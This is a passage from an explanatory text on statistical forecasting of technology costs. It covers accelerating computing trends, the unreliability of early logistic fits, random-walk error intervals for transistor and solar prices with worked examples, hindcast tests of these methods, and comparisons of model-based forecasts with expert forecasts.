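All the formulas so far give a straight line on a logarithmic plot when production grows steadily. Over a century or more, the record of computing bends upwards. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the cost of calculation across seven stages of technology, from clerks with pencils through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes to microprocessors. Between 1850 and 2006 the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. The fall was far from even:

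| Period | Yearly decline in cost (continuous rate) | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The best estimate for the main break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. A forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. The average rate since 1850, about 19% a year, gives a 7-fold improvement over ten years, while the rate after 1995 gives about a 440-fold improvement.

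Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration formally. They used record-breaking values for storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost, which made six series. Five of them began in the nineteenth century. The test used a family of curves for performance y that includes the exponential as a special case:

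y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), which becomes e^(α + βt) as λ approaches zero.

When λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola. Its doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year, and performance becomes infinite at a finite date. If the doubling time were two years today and shrank by 0.1 years each year, it would reach zero in twenty years. λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the study rejected the simple exponential.

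It could not say what should replace the exponential. Two straight segments on the logarithmic plot, with a break between them, fitted about as well as the hyperbola. So did a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

log y = ζ + e^(η + θt).

These curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards. The hyperbola must eventually fail, because no physical quantity becomes infinite. A curve with two segments avoids that problem, but a trend that has broken once can break again, and the curve can't be used to predict when.

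Later hardware data do not show the ever-shorter doubling times that a forecaster would have expected from extending the hyperbola from 2000. In the previous section's series for graphics chips and AI chips, price-performance doubled every 1.7 to 3 years, which is slower than Nordhaus's rate for 1985 to 2006. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus measured whole machines and included running costs.

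Another, simpler explanation for the upward bend is that the record joins several technologies. *What Next?*, an essay on research goals for computing, describes three regimes for price-performance: a doubling every 7 years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year once chip makers could put very many transistors on one chip. Growth within each regime can be exponential, and the overall record accelerates only because each technology improved faster than the one it replaced.

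The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off but holds that a "cascade of S-curves" keeps overall progress going. Particle accelerators followed this pattern. *Big and Small* (2010) recounts that each type improved exponentially until it hit a ceiling and a new type took over, and that the energy of the best machines rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years, doubling about every 1.8 years. The overall growth was an ordinary exponential, not an accelerating one, so a succession of technologies does not guarantee acceleration.

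This makes an exponential at the current technology's rate of improvement a reasonable default for forecasts of about ten years. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that record performance in a whole field follows exponentials over the long term, and that apparent levelling-off is often temporary. One researcher found that a flattening in optical lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, did not last. Longer forecasts depend more on whether a successor technology arrives in time and how fast it improves, and the old trend line contains little information about either.

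### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Since every individual technology has some limit, many forecasters prefer a curve that levels off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, found that S-shaped curves were the most widely used growth curves in the studies it covered. The standard one is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half of L. A common alternative, the Gompertz curve, grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling instead of at half.

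Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the logistic reduces to

y ≈ L · e^(−kt₀) · e^(kt).

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately an exponential whose level depends on the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ only through the product L · e^(−kt₀), where k is the initial growth rate. A curve with a ceiling ten times as high and a suitably later midpoint is therefore practically the same early on. If performance at first doubles every two years, the midpoint needs to move by less than seven years.

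Suppose a forecaster has twelve years of data, during which performance rose from 1 to about 64. Two logistic curves fit them:

- low ceiling: y = 1,000 / (1 + 1,010 · e^(−0.3514t))
- high ceiling: y = 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 · e^(−0.3466t))

| Year | Low ceiling | High ceiling | Exponential, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 16 |
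| 12 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 64 |
| 16 | 215 | 250 | 256 |
| 20 | 527 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 974 | 7,660 | 32,768 |
| 40 | 999 | 9,910 | 1,048,576 |

The two logistic curves differ by at most 1.5% through year 12, far less than the usual error in measuring a chip's price or performance, but by year 40 they differ tenfold. The exponential, which has no ceiling, fits the first twelve years just as well.

The growth rate of a logistic is k(1 − y/L), so the only evidence about the ceiling L is how much growth has slowed. In year 12, performance on the low curve has reached 6% of its ceiling, and the growth rate is only 6% below its initial value, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. *Forecasting* reports a view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint, when the growth rate has already fallen by half. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Theodore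 Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data and arrived at a rule of thumb that the data must cover at least half of the curve's range. But forecasters can't tell whether their data meet this requirement unless they already know the ceiling.

Software will estimate a logistic curve's ceiling even when the data contain too little information to determine it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, warns that fitted logistics tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure permits, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. That choice corrects for the known bias but adds no information about where the ceiling is. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling using only data from the early and middle stages of growth.

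Even a narrow confidence interval can mislead, because its calculation relies on the assumption that the true curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, early sales contain no information about the final total, so the precision of the fit is spurious. Logistic curves are safer when the forecaster knows the ceiling beforehand, as with a test score that cannot exceed 100%.

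## Turning a trend into a probability distribution

An exponential trend gives a single cost for each future date. To assign probabilities to other costs, a forecaster also needs a model of how costs deviate from the trend and, most importantly, how long those deviations last.

### Passing noise and lasting shocks

Suppose a factory fire pushes memory chip prices 20% above their trend this year. If the effect is temporary, prices will return to the old trend line next year. But if the fire set the industry back by several months, all later prices will also be above the old line, and the forecaster should draw a new one starting from today's price.

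Let yₜ be the natural logarithm of cost in year t, and μ the drift, the average yearly change in yₜ. A trend line with passing noise is

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ,

where eₜ is a random deviation that affects only year t. A random walk with drift is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

In this model, each year's change is added to the previous year's value. Applying the formula repeatedly gives yₜ = y₀ + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ, so every shock permanently affects the cost.

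*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of teaching notes, compares the two models when the forecaster knows their parameters exactly. If the yearly noise has standard deviation σ, the 95% interval around the trend line is ±1.96σ no matter how far ahead the forecast is. For the random walk, the interval is ±1.96σ√τ, where τ is the number of years ahead, so it is three times as wide after nine years as after one.

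Real forecasters have to estimate the slope, and an error in the slope matters more the further they extend the line. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the error variance then grows with the square of the horizon in both models. But it grows very slowly for the trend line. By a formula in Clements and Hendry (2000), *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, the variance after T years of data is approximately

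σ²(1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³).

With 38 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the bracket equals 1.21, which widens the interval by only 10%.

That interval is too narrow if shocks last. A random walk can stay on one side of a fitted line for many years, but the regression treats each of those years as separate evidence about the slope. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% and fitted straight lines to them. The regressions put the typical error in the growth rate at 0.04 percentage points, but it was actually 0.51. For a random walk as long and as volatile as the record of transistor costs used below, a regression would typically give a 95% interval for ten years ahead that extends a factor of about 2.4 either side of the forecast. That interval would contain the actual cost only about 60% of the time.

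Two models can give nearly the same central forecast but very different ranges of uncertainty. *9.4 Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, fits both kinds of trend to a series of visitor numbers. Both give growth of 0.17 million people a year, but the forecast intervals are much wider for the stochastic trend, in which shocks accumulate.

The opposite mistake is to fit a random walk to data that return to a line. When Clements and Hendry did this, the reported error in the growth rate was ten times too large. Some costs do return in this way. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that a country's costs for installing solar panels, excluding the panels themselves, move back towards the global average over about five to seven years. For the cost of a technology as a whole, a random walk is the safer assumption,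 because after most improvements and setbacks the industry continues from its new position.

### Deriving the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be if technology costs follow a random walk with drift. The forecaster begins with the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, which requires m + 1 years of data. The estimated drift is their average,

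μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m.

The intermediate years cancel out, so only the first and last costs affect this estimate. The estimated volatility K̂ is the standard deviation of the same changes, and it does depend on every year. The forecast for τ years ahead starts at the latest cost and adds τ years of drift:

ŷₜ₊τ = yₜ + μ̂τ.

The actual cost will be yₜ + μτ plus the sum of the τ shocks still to come. Subtracting the forecast leaves the error,

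error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ).

Each future shock has variance K², and the shocks are independent, so their sum has variance τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The error formula multiplies the mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are also independent, so the two variances add:

variance of error = K²(τ + τ²/m) = K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m.

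The textbook section *3.5 Prediction intervals* gives the same expression for a forecast that extends the average past change. Most of the uncertainty comes from accumulated shocks at short horizons, and from error in the estimated drift once the horizon is longer than the historical record.

One more correction is necessary because the forecaster does not know K and must use the estimate K̂. If K̂ happens to be too low, a normal interval will be too narrow. Student's t distribution allows for this. It resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails, and its shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, here m − 1. The 95% interval for the logarithm of cost is therefore

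ŷₜ₊τ ± c · K̂ · √A,

where c is 2.03 for 37 yearly changes, close to the normal distribution's 1.96, but 2.78 for only five.

### A ten-year forecast for transistors

Farmer and Lafond's record of transistor costs covers 38 years, so m = 37. The drift is −0.50 and the volatility 0.24. A ten-year forecast takes the following steps:

1. Ten years of drift change the logarithm of cost by 10 × (−0.50) = −5.0. Since e⁵ = 148, the median forecast is a cost about 150 times lower.
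2. A = 10 + 10²/37 = 10 + 2.70 = 12.70.
3. The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √12.70 = 0.24 × 3.564 = 0.855.
4. Half the width of the 95% interval is 2.028 × 0.855 = 1.735.
5. Since e^1.735 = 5.7, the interval extends about 5.7-fold either side of the median.

Transistors would therefore become between 26 and 840 times cheaper, with 95% probability. Future shocks account for 10 of the 12.7 units of variance, and more past data could remove only the remaining 2.7. Even with unlimited past data, the interval would extend by more than a factor of four on either side of the central estimate.

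A short record makes the forecast far more uncertain. If the same drift and volatility came from only five yearly changes, A would be 10 + 100/5 = 30 and c would be 2.78. The interval would then extend by a factor of 38 on either side, and the forecast would range from a fourfold to a 5,700-fold fall in cost.

The 150-fold median describes this historical record and would be too optimistic for current AI chips. Their price-performance has doubled every 1.7 to 3 years, slower than the 1.4-year doubling time that a drift of −0.50 implies.

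### When one good year follows another

The derivation assumed that this year's shock contains no information about next year's. In practice, an unusually good year often follows another. One reason is that published figures are often averages over a calendar year. If costs fall sharply in October, this year's average includes only three months of the lower cost, and most of the fall appears in next year's figure. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock arrive a year late:

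yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁,

where vₜ is a new shock with variance σ². A shock of size v raises the logarithm of cost by v in its own year and by θv in the next, so it eventually adds (1 + θ)v. The variance of the yearly changes is K² = (1 + θ²)σ². With θ = 0.63, the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.63/1.397 = 0.45.

The forecast itself stays the same, but its error variance becomes σ²A*. Adding up the contributions of all the shocks gives A*:

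| Shocks | Contribution to A* | Value for transistors, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| The last shock before the record's first yearly change | (θτ/m)² | 0.03 |
| The next m − 1 shocks | (m − 1)(τ(1 + θ)/m)² | 6.99 |
| The latest shock | (θ − τ/m)² | 0.13 |
| Future shocks, except in the final year | (τ − 1)(1 + θ)² | 23.91 |
| The final year's shock | 1 | 1.00 |

The latest shock enters in two ways that partly cancel. Its delayed effect is still to come, but it has already influenced the estimated drift. The five terms simplify to

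A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

For transistors with θ = 0.63, the calculation is:

1. 2(m − 1)θ/m = 2 × 36 × 0.63/37 = 1.226, and θ² = 0.397.
2. A* = −1.26 + (1 + 1.226 + 0.397) × 12.70 = 32.06.
3. The forecaster measures K instead of σ, so A* has to be divided by 1 + θ²: 32.06/1.397 = 22.95.
4. The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √22.95 = 1.150.
5. Multiplying by 2.028 gives 2.332, and e^2.332 = 10.3.

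The interval now extends about tenfold on either side of the median, so the cost falls by a factor of between 14 and 1,500. The formula reduces to A when θ is zero.

θ is hard to estimate from short records, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies. They chose 0.63 because it best reproduced the errors in their hindcasts. The average of the values measured for each technology is only about 0.25, and the transistor record alone gives 0.19.

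| θ | Standard deviation of ten-year error | 95% range either side | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 5.7-fold | 26 to 840 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 7.4-fold | 20 to 1,100 |
| 0.63 | 1.15 | 10.3-fold | 14 to 1,500 |

The interval formula with θ is an approximation. Farmer and Lafond tested it by simulation and found it excellent for records with more than 30 yearly changes but inaccurate for very short ones.

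The distribution also gives the chance of reaching a particular target. If a product becomes viable once transistors are 50 times cheaper, the logarithm of cost has to fall by at least 3.91. The median fall is 5.0, which exceeds the required fall by 1.09, or 0.95 standard deviations when θ = 0.63. The probability of reaching the target is then about 82%, compared with 89% when θ = 0.

### Why forecast the median?

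The logarithm of cost is roughly normal in this model, so cost is roughly log-normal, which is a skewed distribution. Its median is e raised to the forecast logarithm, and its mean is the median times e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the error. In the transistor example with θ = 0.63, s²/2 is 0.66, so the mean cost is 1.9 times the median.

The mean also depends on whether the forecaster measures cost or its inverse, performance per dollar. For the same transistors, mean cost falls 77-fold over the ten years, while mean performance per dollar rises 287-fold. Median cost falls 148-fold, and median performance per dollar rises by the same factor.

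Another reason Farmer and Lafond prefer the median is that it does not require an estimate of the variance. Uncertainty about the drift adds a term in τ² to the variance, which eventually makes the mean rise even though the median keeps falling. For a technology with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and five yearly changes on record, the log-normal mean stops falling after about 20 years and then rises without limit, because costs soar in a few scenarios. If the forecaster uses Student's t, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, the mean is infinite at every horizon. Someone budgeting for average spending still needs a mean, but should calculate it over a plausible range of costs and check how much of it comes from the extremes.

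### Faster improvement comes with more volatility

Across the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond analysed, the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was. Milk production improved about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02. Computer memory (DRAM) had a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, and DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. A straight line through all the technologies gives

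K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (−μ),

and accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Another possible reason is that progress comes in jumps. A technology with bigger jumps would have both a faster average rate and larger deviations from it.

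Forecasters can use the relation to check a suspiciously smooth record. For a drift of −0.50, it predicts a volatility of 0.40, well above the 0.24 of transistors. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives extreme cases such as DNA sequencing less influence, predicts 0.31. With θ = 0.63, these volatilities would widen the transistor interval from 10-fold either side to between 20-fold and 50-fold. Thirty-seven yearly changes are enough to justify using 0.24 for transistors, but five or six smooth years would not be enough to justify a similarly low volatility for a new and fast-moving technology.

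### The chance that one technology overtakes another

Two distributional forecasts can be compared directly. Let S be a challenger and C its rival, and let Z = y_C − y_S, so that S is cheaper whenever Z is positive. If both costs follow random walks with independent shocks, and both records have the same length, Z is approximately normal with

mean = (current gap, y_C − y_S) + τ(μ_C − μ_S),

variance = (K_S² + K_C²) · A*/(1 + θ²).

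The probability that S is cheaper in year τ is Φ(mean / √variance), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar modules in 2013, with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. The imaginary rival cost a third as much and had no trend. The initial gap is ln(1/3) = −1.10, which a drift of −0.10 closes in 11 years. The formula then gives these probabilities that solar modules are cheaper:

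| Years ahead | Rival's cost does not fluctuate (K_C = 0) | Rival as volatile as solar (K_C = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 78% | 71% |

A more volatile rival reaches a 50% chance of being ahead on the same date, but its chances on other dates are closer to 50%. It is therefore more likely to be ahead before that date and less likely to be ahead after it.

Independence is often a poor assumption for two kinds of chip, because the same factories may make both. Shared shocks move both costs in the same direction, so they partly cancel in the comparison. If the shocks have correlation r, the variance falls by 2rK_SK_C × A*/(1 + θ²). With equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.5, the probabilities in the right-hand column become those in the left-hand column. The formula also applies only to a chosen year, and the date of the first crossing needs a different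 calculation.

### Distributions under Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues derived the equivalent formulas for Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production. Let Xₜ be the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The model is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = −wXₜ + ηₜ,

where w is Wright's exponent and ηₜ is a shock with standard deviation σ_η. Shocks accumulate here too, so cost can wander permanently away from the experience curve. The forecaster estimates w by a regression through the origin, and the error variance is

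σ_η² · [τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)].

The τ again comes from future shocks, and the fraction comes from the error in estimating w. If production always grows at the same rate r, the fraction becomes (τr)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, which makes the formula identical to the one for Moore's law. Uneven past growth shrinks the fraction because it makes w easier to estimate, but for transistors the effect is tiny.

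In Lafond and colleagues' data, transistors have w = 0.849 and σ_η = 0.226, and the logarithm of their cumulative production grew by an average of 0.582 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.122. If that average growth continues for ten years:

1. Future X adds up to 5.82, so the median change in log cost is −0.849 × 5.82 = −4.94, a 140-fold fall.
2. The sum of past X² is about 37 × (0.582² + 0.122²) = 13.1, so the fraction is 5.82²/13.1 = 2.59.
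3. The standard deviation is 0.226 × √12.59 = 0.80, and the 95% interval extends 5.1-fold either side.

Lafond and colleagues also allowed for correlated shocks, using a parameter ρ that works like θ. Their value of 0.19, an average across technologies, widens the interval to about 6.5-fold. This is narrower than the tenfold interval for Moore's law, mostly because it was calculated with 0.19 instead of 0.63. With θ = 0.19, the interval for Moore's law is 7.4-fold.

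The same formula gives a range for the earlier example, in which transistor output stays flat for ten years. Future X adds up to only 1.92, and the 95% interval around the fivefold fall in cost runs from 1.2-fold to 22-fold when shocks are uncorrelated. A forecaster can therefore give separate distributions for a boom and a slump in chip building.

Each of these distributions holds only if future production is known. Suppose instead that the forecaster is uncertain about cumulative production in ten years by a factor of seven either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.0 in its logarithm. Multiplying this by w gives a standard deviation of 0.849 in the logarithm of cost. If uncertainty about production is independent of the shocks to cost, the total standard deviation rises from 0.80 to √(0.80² + 0.849²) = 1.17, and the interval widens from 5-fold to about 10-fold on either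 side.

### Simulation when there is no formula

Many forecasts break the assumptions behind these formulas. Production may slow as a market fills, or the forecast may concern the sum of several costs. Monte Carlo simulation handles such cases by drawing random values for the uncertain inputs, calculating the outcome, and repeating this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an event happens estimates its probability.

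It is wise to begin with a case that has a known answer. To reproduce the transistor forecast with uncorrelated shocks:

1. Draw a plausible volatility by multiplying 0.24 by √(36/q), where q is a random value from the chi-squared distribution with 36 degrees of freedom.
2. Draw a drift from a normal distribution centred on −0.50, with a standard deviation equal to that volatility divided by √37, or about 0.04.
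3. Draw ten yearly shocks with that volatility, add them to ten years of drift, and convert the total from a logarithm to a cost ratio.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

The remaining results should extend about 5.7-fold either side of the median. A common shortcut skips the first two steps and uses −0.50 and 0.24 in every run. This gives a spread of only 4.4-fold either side, because it treats the estimates as exact.

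Once the program reproduces the formula, the forecaster can change the model. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, replaced the normally distributed shocks with ones that make extreme years more common. This raised errors mostly at short horizons, since extreme years tend to average out over a decade. It did not explain why real forecasts had missed by more than the uncorrelated model predicts.

Forecasters often use simulation to add up costs, because a sum of log-normal costs has no simple distribution. They might also split a total cost into its parts, because the parts can fall at different rates. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power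 will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35, whereas a single trend line through the total cost would have no floor. For solar power, where both parts have fallen 12% a year, they forecast a median of about $8.

### Correlated inputs

A forecaster who splits a total into parts must also decide whether the errors in those parts go together. For two inputs that multiply, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in their logarithms and correlation r, the variance of the logarithm of the product is

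s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂.

Drawing every input independently amounts to setting r to zero. The mistake gets worse as the number of inputs rises. If each input is uncertain by a factor of two either way, the product is uncertain by these factors:

| Correlation between inputs | Two inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |

Correlation also widens the range of a sum. Suppose the median forecasts for a server's processor and memory costs in ten years are equal, and each cost has a 95% range from a quarter of its median to four times its median. If the two costs always move together, the total has the same fourfold range either side of its median. If they are independent, a high cost for one often coincides with a moderate cost for the other, and the range shrinks to a little under threefold either side. Independence also makes the median total about 11%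 higher than the sum of the two medians, because a high cost adds more dollars than a low one saves.

Simulating shocks with correlation r takes one extra line of code. The forecaster draws two independent standard normal values, z₁ and z₂, uses z₁ for one input and r·z₁ + √(1 − r²)·z₂ for the other, and multiplies each by that input's volatility. The forecaster should correlate the uncertain drifts in the same way if a common cause, such as industry-wide investment, could make both trends too optimistic.

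Past data can suggest a value for r, but estimates from short records are unreliable. Two unrelated series of 15 yearly changes will often have a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance. Running the simulation with several values of r shows whether the decision depends on it.

Running more simulations makes the percentiles more precise but cannot correct a wrong model. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts usually miss by more than the model's fit to past data suggests.

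## Testing the method on past data and spotting broken trends

The error formulas for a random walk hold only if a technology's drift stays roughly constant and its shocks behave as the model assumes. Waiting ten years to check each forecast is impractical, so forecasters test these assumptions by hindcasting.

### How a hindcast works

Farmer and Lafond ran the most thorough test of this kind. For each technology they followed these steps:

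1. Choose a past date and hide all later data.
2. Estimate the drift and volatility from the last five yearly changes before that date.
3. Forecast the cost for every later year in the record.
4. Subtract each forecast from the actual cost, both in logarithms, and divide by the estimated volatility. This puts errors for milk and memory chips on the same scale.
5. Move the date forward a year and repeat until the record runs out.

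Five changes are too few for a good forecast, but a short window leaves more years to test forecasts against. A record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so the 38 years of transistor costs yield 528.

These 528 forecasts are far from independent. Ten-year forecasts made in 1970 and 1971 share nine of their ten future shocks and four of the five changes behind their drift estimates, so one surprising year affects many forecast errors. After the first six years, the transistor record has room for only three non-overlapping ten-year periods. Lafond and colleagues note the same problem in their test of Wright's law. A standard significance test would treat every forecast as independent evidence and greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

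Farmer and Lafond solved this by simulation. For each technology, they used the random-walk model to generate an artificial cost record with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one. They hindcast these records the same way as the real ones and repeated the process thousands of times. The artificial errors overlap just as the real ones do, so their spread shows how much the results could vary by chance if the model were true.

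### What the test found

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used these to make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what it would have been if each year's shock were independent of the last, which made typical errors about 40% larger.

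Letting part of each shock arrive a year late, with θ = 0.63, made the predicted size of the errors match the actual size. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to produce the match, so it is not independent evidence. But a single value had to fit 20 forecast horizons at once, and the errors also had roughly the predicted distribution. By three measures of mismatch, 16% to 21% of the artificial datasets fitted that distribution worse than the real data did. With θ = 0.25, the average across the records, at most about 1% did.

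The higher value may compensate for something the model lacks, such as occasional changes in drift. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear structural breaks in their data but did not model them. Those breaks still contributed to the errors that θ = 0.63 reproduces. A forecaster who uses that value therefore already allows for breaks of ordinary size and frequency, and widening the interval again for them would count them twice.

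Trend breaks were also too infrequent to make old data useless. Forecast errors kept shrinking as the estimation window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they would if drifts were constant.

Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there is little data beyond that. Only nine of the 53 technologies have the 26 years of data needed for a 20-year test, and only two of those, transistors and computer memory, are computing technologies. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of all the forecasts, but giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results. Nearly three-quarters of the technologies are chemicals or metals, so the test offers only indirect support for the error bars on chip forecasts.

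### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, which a forecaster working in the past could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year.

Filtering technologies by their whole record has a limited effect on the size of the errors. In the random-walk model, the error relative to volatility does not depend on the drift, so a technology with no trend should be as easy to forecast as one that improves steadily. The filter is a bigger problem for technologies that improve for a while and then get worse. Forecasts that extended their early trends would have been badly wrong, but the filter tends to remove these cases. The published test therefore probably understates the chance that progress stops.

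Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the dataset and got similar results. But both halves came from the technologies that had passed the filter, so this does not answer the objection. A fairer test would include every technology that had improved significantly by the date of each forecast, whatever happened to it later. Even that test would leave out inventions that failed before anyone recorded their costs.

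### A solar forecast, thirteen years on

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. With a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and θ = 0.63, their formula gives a median of $0.22 for 2026, in 2013 dollars, and a 95% interval from about $0.04 to $1.20.

By 17 November 2026 the benchmark price for modules exported from China was $0.106, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). American prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so that is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. The price fell by about 18% a year in continuous terms, almost twice the forecast rate, and ended at about a third of the median forecast. It is still inside the interval, since under the model the probability of a price this low or lower was about 10%.

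The comparison is rough because the Chinese price excludes shipping and tariffs. Doubling it to allow for them would bring it closer to the median. Long solar records have a similar problem, since a change of source can look like a change in trend. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), for example, joins three sources and uses European prices from 2010 onwards. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to technology. pv magazine reported a price of $0.089 in October 2025, which had risen to $0.115 by January 2026 as buyers adjusted to the end of Chinese export rebates and to more expensive solar cells, according to its *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026).

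Solar electricity cost more than forecast in 2025, even though module prices fell far below their forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, and noted that electricity from large plants cost about two-thirds as much. Interpolating gives roughly 2.3 cents for large plants in 2025. The actual figure was 4.4 cents, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, or about 3 cents after adjusting for inflation, which is above the forecast but well within its error range. The cost of solar electricity also includes land, labour and financing, which do not follow the module trend.

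### Models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked two kinds of forecast against actual energy technology costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. One kind came from expert elicitation, a structured survey that asks specialists for a range of future costs. The other came from four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law, using only data available at the time. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies covered: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen.

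The models did better. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods produced medians that were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would be a structural break shared by several technologies.

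Six technologies are not much evidence. A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time, and these technologies went through the same decade under similar policies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* itself warns against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases.

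The finding about narrow ranges is more secure because it agrees with other work. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts' forecasts are often seriously overconfident. The direction of the error varies. Farmer and Lafond cite American forecasts of nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, whereas experts' forecasts of wind power costs were too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compared a 2015 expert survey with later costs and found that most experts had not anticipated the fall. But a trend line would also have missed the fall for onshore wind, because each doubling of experience was cutting costs two to four times as much as it had historically.

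Experts may be more useful when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When the method's developers tested it on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method could help with a new kind of chip that has no cost record to extrapolate.

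### Why clock speeds stalled

Trends in computing have also broken. Between 1993 and 2002 the clock speed of Intel's fastest PC processor rose from 66 megahertz to 3.06 gigahertz (GHz), doubling about every 20 months. It reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and then stopped rising.

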